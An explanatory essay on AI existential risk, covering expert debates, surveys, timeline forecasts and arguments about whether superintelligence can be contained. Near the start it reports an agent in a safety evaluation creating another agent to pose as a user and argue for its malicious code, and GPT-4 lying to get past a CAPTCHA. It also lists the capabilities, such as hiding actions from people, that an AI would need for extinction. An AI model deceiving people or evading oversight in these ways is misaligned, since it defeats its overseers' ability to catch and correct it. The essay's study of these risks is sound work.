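In 2023 Mitchell could reasonably point out that AI did little on its own. Newspapers had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots off websites, and lied to the worker. Mitchell found that a human had guided the model with prompts, suggested the hiring service and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. By 2026 developers were giving agents tools to act with. In the British safety evaluation that Christiano described in Toronto, one agent created another to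 pose as a user and argue for its malicious code. This was the kind of conduct Bengio had in mind, whether or not the agent wanted anything.

LeCun's position also depends on how developers build the machines. He said they will build them to be subservient, which assumes that they could build them otherwise. He called the language models of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would stay unsafe if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence, though he did not expect scaling to do that. His claim about containment therefore rests partly on his view that present methods are limited.

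Two of the three routes to catastrophe that Tegmark described to Griffiths don't require an AI with harmful goals of its own. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible could order an obedient AI to do it. Or companies, armies and governments could hand over decisions to AI one by one, because those that refused would lose to those that didn't, until humans controlled nothing and were no longer needed. The missing-drives objection therefore makes one route less likely but doesn't rule out catastrophe.

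#### How hard it is to kill everyone

The other objection is that humanity would be hard to exterminate, even for a very clever attacker. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined this with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

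Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team also considered the release of industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million tons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans produce in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth.

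The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not out of the question. An AI would need all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from everyone else
- the ability to keep going once society, and the people who maintained it, had gone

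Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

Vermeer's study is the best support for the view that extinction would be hard to cause, but it could not rule extinction out. Extinction is also the most demanding outcome to test. A nuclear war that left scattered survivors would not count as extinction in Vermeer's study, but it would count as an AI catastrophe under a definition that includes the collapse of civilisation. Permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. The third premise is therefore weakest for extinction and stronger for other catastrophic outcomes. On this evidence, π should be high for catastrophe broadly defined, and a figure near zero would be hard to justify.

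### The Munk Debate

The best-known public debate on the subject mixed these senses of "possible." On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall.

Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion, and Mitchell and LeCun, then at Meta, argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). Rudyard Griffiths moderated. The table condenses the writer Karl von Wendt's summary of the debaters' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

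| Speaker | Is superhuman AI achievable in the foreseeable future? | Does AI pose an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | yes | yes, with a probability above 10% |
| Bengio | yes, in 5 to 20 years | yes, through misuse or loss of control |
| LeCun | yes, though important elements are missing | no, because people will keep it under control |
| Mitchell | no | no, because the fear has no scientific basis |

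LeCun sided with his opponents rather than his partner, Mitchell, on whether superhuman AI is achievable. He opposed the motion because he was confident that developers could contain such AI, while Mitchell opposed it mainly because she thought it was a long way off. Someone who voted against the motion could therefore have held either view.

*Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. Byrnes favoured the motion, but his list is useful to both sides.

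- **Precautions:** LeCun saw no threat because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to city fires. An outside observer can say that they rarely spread, but the fire chief who prevents them has to treat them as a serious danger.
- **Timing:** all four argued about dates and about the limits of language models, though the motion mentioned neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes writes, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat.
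- **Mood:** both sides chose arguments partly for the general impression they gave.
- **Policy:** speakers moved from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it.
- **Priorities:** Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that this assumes the risk is negligible, which was the point in dispute.

For Byrnes, the real disagreement with Mitchell is whether the chance is more like 10% or "1-in-a-gazillion".

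The two sides disagreed about how probable a catastrophe was, and the motion also turned on probability. If it had asked only whether a catastrophe was physically possible, the opponents would have had to concede, because according to Video Highlight they called the risk negligible rather than zero. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Griffiths defined the outcome strictly, as the end of civilisation or a setback from which it could never recover, but did not specify how probable it had to be. The audience therefore had to decide whether the threat was worth planning for without knowing what probability was enough or whether to account for the precautions people would take. Tegmark and Bengio sometimes argued as if possibility were enough, saying that people should take the risk seriously because they could not rule it out.

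Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported 61% to 39%, but a comment below his post gives the final count as 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) confirms that the opponents won with a swing of three points.

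A notice from Munk Debates (2023) states that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. But the count shows only the net change, because people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. It is also unknown how many people answered the email, so a three-point swing could easily be noise.

### The Harvard event

A survey question can remove some of this ambiguity by telling people what to assume. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that did this at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

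About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", choosing from seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

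The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most; nine raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The results therefore show how one event affected one audience, but are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

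The answer options are also slightly confusing. The 20–40% range was labelled "possible but unlikely", which suggests that anything less probable is not possible. The lowest range, under 5%, combined "very unlikely" with "impossible", so someone who thought a catastrophe physically impossible would have ticked the same box as someone who gave it a 4% chance.

People answering the question also had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This excludes laws, treaties and shutdowns imposed from outside, which removes much of the containment question. It does not exclude the companies' own safety work, though some people may have read it that way. The assumption also removes part of the timing question, since governments could otherwise delay the arrival of dangerous systems, and the question had no deadline.

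An attendee could therefore answer 70% and still be fairly hopeful. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will step in, and that they will succeed if they do, her overall estimate is 20% of 70%, or 14%.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered almost the same question without that assumption, and their median answer was 5%. The two surveys also differed in who answered, in the format of the answers and in date, and AI advanced a great deal in the two years or more between them. The difference between 5% and 50% therefore can't be attributed only to the protection that people expect from governments.

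## When could it happen?

LeCun's doubts about language models and Mitchell's belief that superhuman AI is a long way off are claims about timing, not possibility. Forecasts range from "it is already here" to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

### What the date is a date of

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*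 (Kanchwala, 2026). He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Huang and Hassabis may agree about what GPT-6 Astra can do and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

Superintelligence would come later than AGI, perhaps by months and perhaps by decades. Full automation of work would also need machines that can do physical jobs. A catastrophe could come before AGI, because the system that caused it need not be an AGI. A program good only at designing pathogens could help a terrorist before any machine matched an office worker.

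The large surveys collect forecasts for AGI or something similar, not for the catastrophe-capable system in F(H), so their dates could be too early or too late for that system.

### The 2016 survey of AI fellows

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He was answering the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide audience. As evidence, Etzioni cited a survey of people with long and distinguished careers in the field.

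According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the field's main American association sent 193 of its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016. The association quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
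| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and, according to the bioethics site BioEdge, reported that 92% of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The sum is right, but it groups people who think superintelligence is impossible with people who expect it in 2042. The figure also doesn't measure views on danger, because the survey had no question about it.

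The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this objection in the same magazine. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni was using his answer as evidence against a threat Russell had been warning about. Dafoe and Russell add in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's book does not depend on an early date. Bostrom himself thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

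Etzioni had also criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe one they ran in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that. Most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed could have given the same answer. Unlike Etzioni, Müller and Bostrom also asked about consequences. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity. This is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than it sounds, because only 29 of the 100 replied and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than catastrophe.

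Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, because experts who pick the period they think most likely aren't claiming to be certain that superintelligence will arrive.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not withdraw his reading of the survey. He had never said the danger was impossible, and Inverse quotes him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. He and Russell therefore agreed that superintelligence might be dangerous and was probably more than 25 years away, but disagreed about whether a danger that distant needed attention in 2016.

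### "Too far away to worry about"

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gave Etzioni's view its best-known form when he compared worrying about superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", a line quoted in *Superintelligence FAQ*. Written out, the argument has two premises:

1. A system able to cause a catastrophe is at least T years away.
2. Preparing for such a system takes less than T years.
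3. So nobody needs to start preparing yet.

People usually state only premise 1, but the conclusion does not follow without premise 2. For example, a 25-year-old is about 40 years from retirement but should still start saving soon, because building up a pension takes most of that time. Dafoe and Russell say that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

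Premise 2 has some merit. Someone trying in 1990 to make today's AI agents safe would have had no similar systems to study. Much of the work might have been useless, and researchers with real systems could have done the rest faster. But training researchers, passing laws and negotiating treaties take years, however the machines are eventually designed.

Nobody knows how long adequate preparation would take. Dafoe and Russell point out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem of giving machines the right objectives in 1960, and that it was still unsolved 56 years later. That delay is a reason not to assume that a solution will come quickly, though it doesn't show that one needs half a century, because few people worked on the problem for most of that time.

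The argument also assumes that T is known. Dafoe and Russell give the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. They chose a striking case, and other technologies, such as fusion power, have taken much longer than their promoters promised. Still, someone deciding when to start preparing needs to know how likely an early arrival is, not just which year is most likely.

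### Two wordings, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, the research group that documented Etzioni's survey, also runs large surveys. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains that random subsets of the respondents received different versions of similar questions.

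One version of the question was about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both versions, people were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The pooled forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

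Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should also be better at every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap between the two forecasts. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. Only the question about tasks asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, suggests in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that people may have pictured jobs that humans would keep anyway, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully.

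Another change of wording had a large effect. Some people received a probability and had to supply a year, while others received a year and had to supply a probability. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that researchers must also make several judgement calls to turn a few answers from each person into a single curve.

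Changes in forecasts between surveys with the same wording are more informative than the dates themselves. AI Impacts had asked the same questions in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In little more than a year, the forecast date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at every profession would exist two years after machines first beat humans at all tasks, and a 60% chance after 30 years. Someone who accepted the survey's medians would expect human-level AI in the 2040s but might not expect superintelligence until the 2070s.

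In December 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), their median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This is one question about one field, but the 28-year error is a reason to treat the same researchers' other late dates with caution.

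### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by forecasting geopolitical questions accurately. The institute also surveys the public for comparison. Because it surveys the same panel repeatedly, it can tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 white paper, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

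Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It counted a commercially available system as AGI if it met two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives a different test, which requires AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so AI could meet the two tests at different times.

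The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives at some point, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than 50%. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and a 50% chance by 2050 if it comes at all, gives it a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

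These numbers weaken the argument that AGI is too far away to worry about. Suppose preparation takes 15 years. If it starts now, it ends in 2041, and there is slightly more than a 20% chance that AGI arrives first. If it starts in ten years, the chance is slightly more than 40%. Waiting is therefore unsafe even with a median date 24 years away, unless preparation takes much less than 15 years or AGI is not dangerous.

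The panel's experts and superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance since 2025. In its first wave and again in Wave 8, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. The institute reports no such comparison for the date of AGI, so these figures do not show that experts now expect it earlier. The panel gave its forecasts of catastrophic risk in Wave 9.

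In 2025 the institute gave the panel three scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and that people who expected less had no option to choose. The institute's side replied that it had asked for the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

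The critics also objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, although the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist could be confident that 23% of colleagues would choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report, which now gives the figures as expected shares of the panel. Wave 8's question about AGI also depends on what panellists will agree on, but it asks for a probability.

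### Shorter forecasts and the task-length trend

Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median forecast for AGI was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Metaculus's definition requires some skill with robots but not the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most office jobs.

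| Who | When asked | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI better at all tasks | 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI better at all occupations | 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | about 40% by 2050 | calculated from Forecasting Research Institute |
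| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | broad human-level cognition | in two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | Digg |

Legg's figure and the panel's are compatible if a system passes Legg's lower bar in 2027 and takes another 20 years to beat strong professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price. That delay would surprise most people who expect minimal AGI next year, so Legg and the panel probably disagree on more than definitions.

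The evidence forecasters cite most often for early dates comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

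METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The pace has since increased. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

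A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. At the recent pace, models would reach it in autumn 2028, and at the older pace in summer 2030. But several problems prevent this calculation from giving a date for AGI.

One problem is measuring how long tasks take people. Few people have time to spend a week on a test, and in the January version of its test METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the rest, so the uncertainty is large. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that her prediction already looked too low by early March, when one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

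Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

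Where AGI would be on the chart is also unclear. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to forecast a more limited milestone, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. They say nobody knows what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

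The largest problem is that METR's headline tasks have answers a computer can check, and much human work does not. The November update included some work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when they can check that a program runs or a proof is valid, but hard when it takes years to find out whether a research direction was good.

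Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI shows the same weakness in real workplaces. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the tasks AI can complete are 33 times as long in Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam converted his benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability rather than using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which suggests that success on tidy tasks overstates what AI can do reliably in an ordinary job.

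Catastrophe could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is right, forecasts that extend the older trend will predict dates that are too late.

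The choice between Legg's date and the panel's thus depends a good deal on whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Forecasters have recently underestimated progress, which favours earlier dates, but mostly on checkable tasks. The panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

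### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One way to decide whom to believe about catastrophe might be to look at who has predicted well before. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose wide range of answers came up earlier. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and existential risk in general. They answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, where they read one another's reasons and tried to persuade one another.

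They mostly failed. According to the institute's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist with 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The institute followed up in 2023 with a smaller adversarial collaboration between people from the two camps.

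The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of such low probabilities. When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for the odds as "1 in" some number, and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The tournament's participants had more practice with probabilities, but the size of the effect is a reason not to take the difference between 0.38% and 3% too literally.

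The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with the outcomes of 38 short-term questions, which were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
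| The score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

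The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that, in another group, people who expected human-level AI early predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it late.

The best forecasters were neither all worried nor all calm, so an outsider can't simply adopt their view instead of following the arguments. Nor can anyone dismiss a low estimate of risk by citing superforecasters' misses on AI, or a high one by citing their reputation. But the test was weak, because it covered 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and the participants' accuracy varied too little to reveal much. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this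 a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

Even a perfect record on AI benchmarks would be evidence only about timing. 80,000 Hours reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, so they must have thought it at least that likely by 2100. AGI can stand in here for the dangerous system. If the superforecasters had learned in 2022 that AGI was certain to arrive this century, their probability of its arrival would have risen at most fourfold, and their estimate of extinction risk would have risen from 0.38% to at most about 1.5%. That is only half of the AI specialists' 3%, and the specialists' estimate would rise too if they had been unsure that AGI was coming. The calculation is rough because medians from separate questions do not describe any one person, but it suggests that much of the gap came from different expectations about what would happen once such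 a system existed.

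## Can developers contain it?

If the tournament's two camps differed mainly over what would happen once a dangerous system existed, they differed over q, the probability that developers and society keep it from causing a catastrophe. People tend to sum up their view of q as "AI can be controlled" or "AI can't be controlled", but each sentence can express at least four different claims.

### Four claims about containment

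- **In principle:** a way of containing the system exists, whether or not anybody has found it.
- **A careful developer:** a developer with enough time, money and caution could find it and use it.
- **Actual developers:** the companies and governments that build such systems will use it, even while they compete with one another.
- **Society:** if a developer fails, everyone else will keep the damage below the level of a catastrophe.

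Luck aside, each of the first three claims depends on the one before it, because a hurried company can't do something that even a careful one couldn't. But someone can accept the first two and deny the third, so an engineer who says people know how to confine an AI agent and a campaigner who says companies in a race will skip the work can both be right. Christiano was assuming development at full speed when he gave his "coin flip" odds, and he hoped for better odds if governments slowed it, so he seems to doubt the third claim more than the first. Yampolskiy denies the first, while LeCun's comparison with jet aircraft is about what developers can do with proper safety standards.

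The fourth claim does not depend on the others. If d is the probability that developers succeed, and s is the probability that society limits the damage when they fail, then:

**q = d + (1 − d) × s**

Suppose one person sets d at 0.75 and s at 0.2, and another sets d at 0.2 and s at 0.75. Both get q = 0.8. If they then learn that a developer has lost control of a dangerous system, both set d to 0. The first person's q falls to 0.2, while the second's falls only to 0.75.

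### The argument from computability

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use mathematics to argue against the first claim. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program.

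Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program stops when run on its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the prediction is that the program stops, and stops otherwise. If the programmer runs the contrary program on its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong. It therefore can't exist. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no procedure can solve every case of it.

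Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure, Harm, can always tell whether a program will harm humans when run on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that harms humans.
3. Running T hurts nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops, and only if T stops.
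4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If it is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Nothing can do that, so Harm does not exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, would take the state of the world as its input, and would have at least one harmful action available. The paper calls the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to determine whether any given program would harm humans. The paper argues that no algorithm can do this in every case, so it concludes that no such strategy can be computed.

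The five steps are valid, but they show only that no procedure works for every program. People can often settle the question for a particular one. For example, a program that prints one word and ends will clearly stop. A harder example, which the paper itself uses, is the "busy beaver", the program of a given size, on a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most marks before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 five-state candidates remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the leading candidate, a program that writes 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. The example shows that people can solve some cases of a problem that is undecidable in general, but not that anyone could analyse a superintelligent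 AI, which would be vastly larger than a five-state program.

The definition of "containable" is also demanding because it requires the control strategy to permit every harmless action. A developer could instead refuse to run any program that nobody has shown to be safe. This rule would contain the dangerous programs, but it would fail the definition because it would also block many harmless ones. In the extreme case, the developer would never switch the machine on. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that total isolation would forgo the benefits of superintelligence, but that loss does not make containment impossible.

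A guard also doesn't have to predict everything. With HaltHarm, the guard could let T run and step in just before the harmful action, without knowing beforehand whether T would stop. The guard would have to recognise the action as harmful, which might be very hard if it were a persuasive message or the recipe for an unfamiliar molecule. But that difficulty comes from not knowing enough about people or chemistry, not from the halting problem.

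Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate some of this. Engineers already prove that certain programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave as specified, but the proofs work only for highly restricted programs. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. They also concede that their reasoning applies to ordinary software. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off events that end in nuclear war, yet people use phones with confidence. They think computability theory can't answer whether superintelligence could have the same "practical safety". The theorem rules out a universal, error-free checker, but q could still be 0.1 or 0.999.

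### Only one try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that containment will fail. They accept that people might one day learn to build a superintelligence safely, but claim that nobody can do so with anything like present methods and understanding. Their argument does not rely on computability.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with how developers make AI. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't tell from the result what its goals are. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, though humans now make sweeteners that supply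 none.

If a superintelligence's goals differed from what its developers intended, human control would usually interfere with those goals, and the system would be able to remove that control. The developers' methods therefore have to work on the first system with this ability, after being tested only on systems without it. Most engineers learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of these methods to learn from it.

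Yudkowsky and Soares think that controlling a superintelligence combines three difficulties that good engineers have struggled with in other fields. Engineers can't bring a space probe back for repair after launch. A nuclear reactor can run away faster than its operators can react. In computer security, an intelligent opponent searches for a flaw that the defenders missed.

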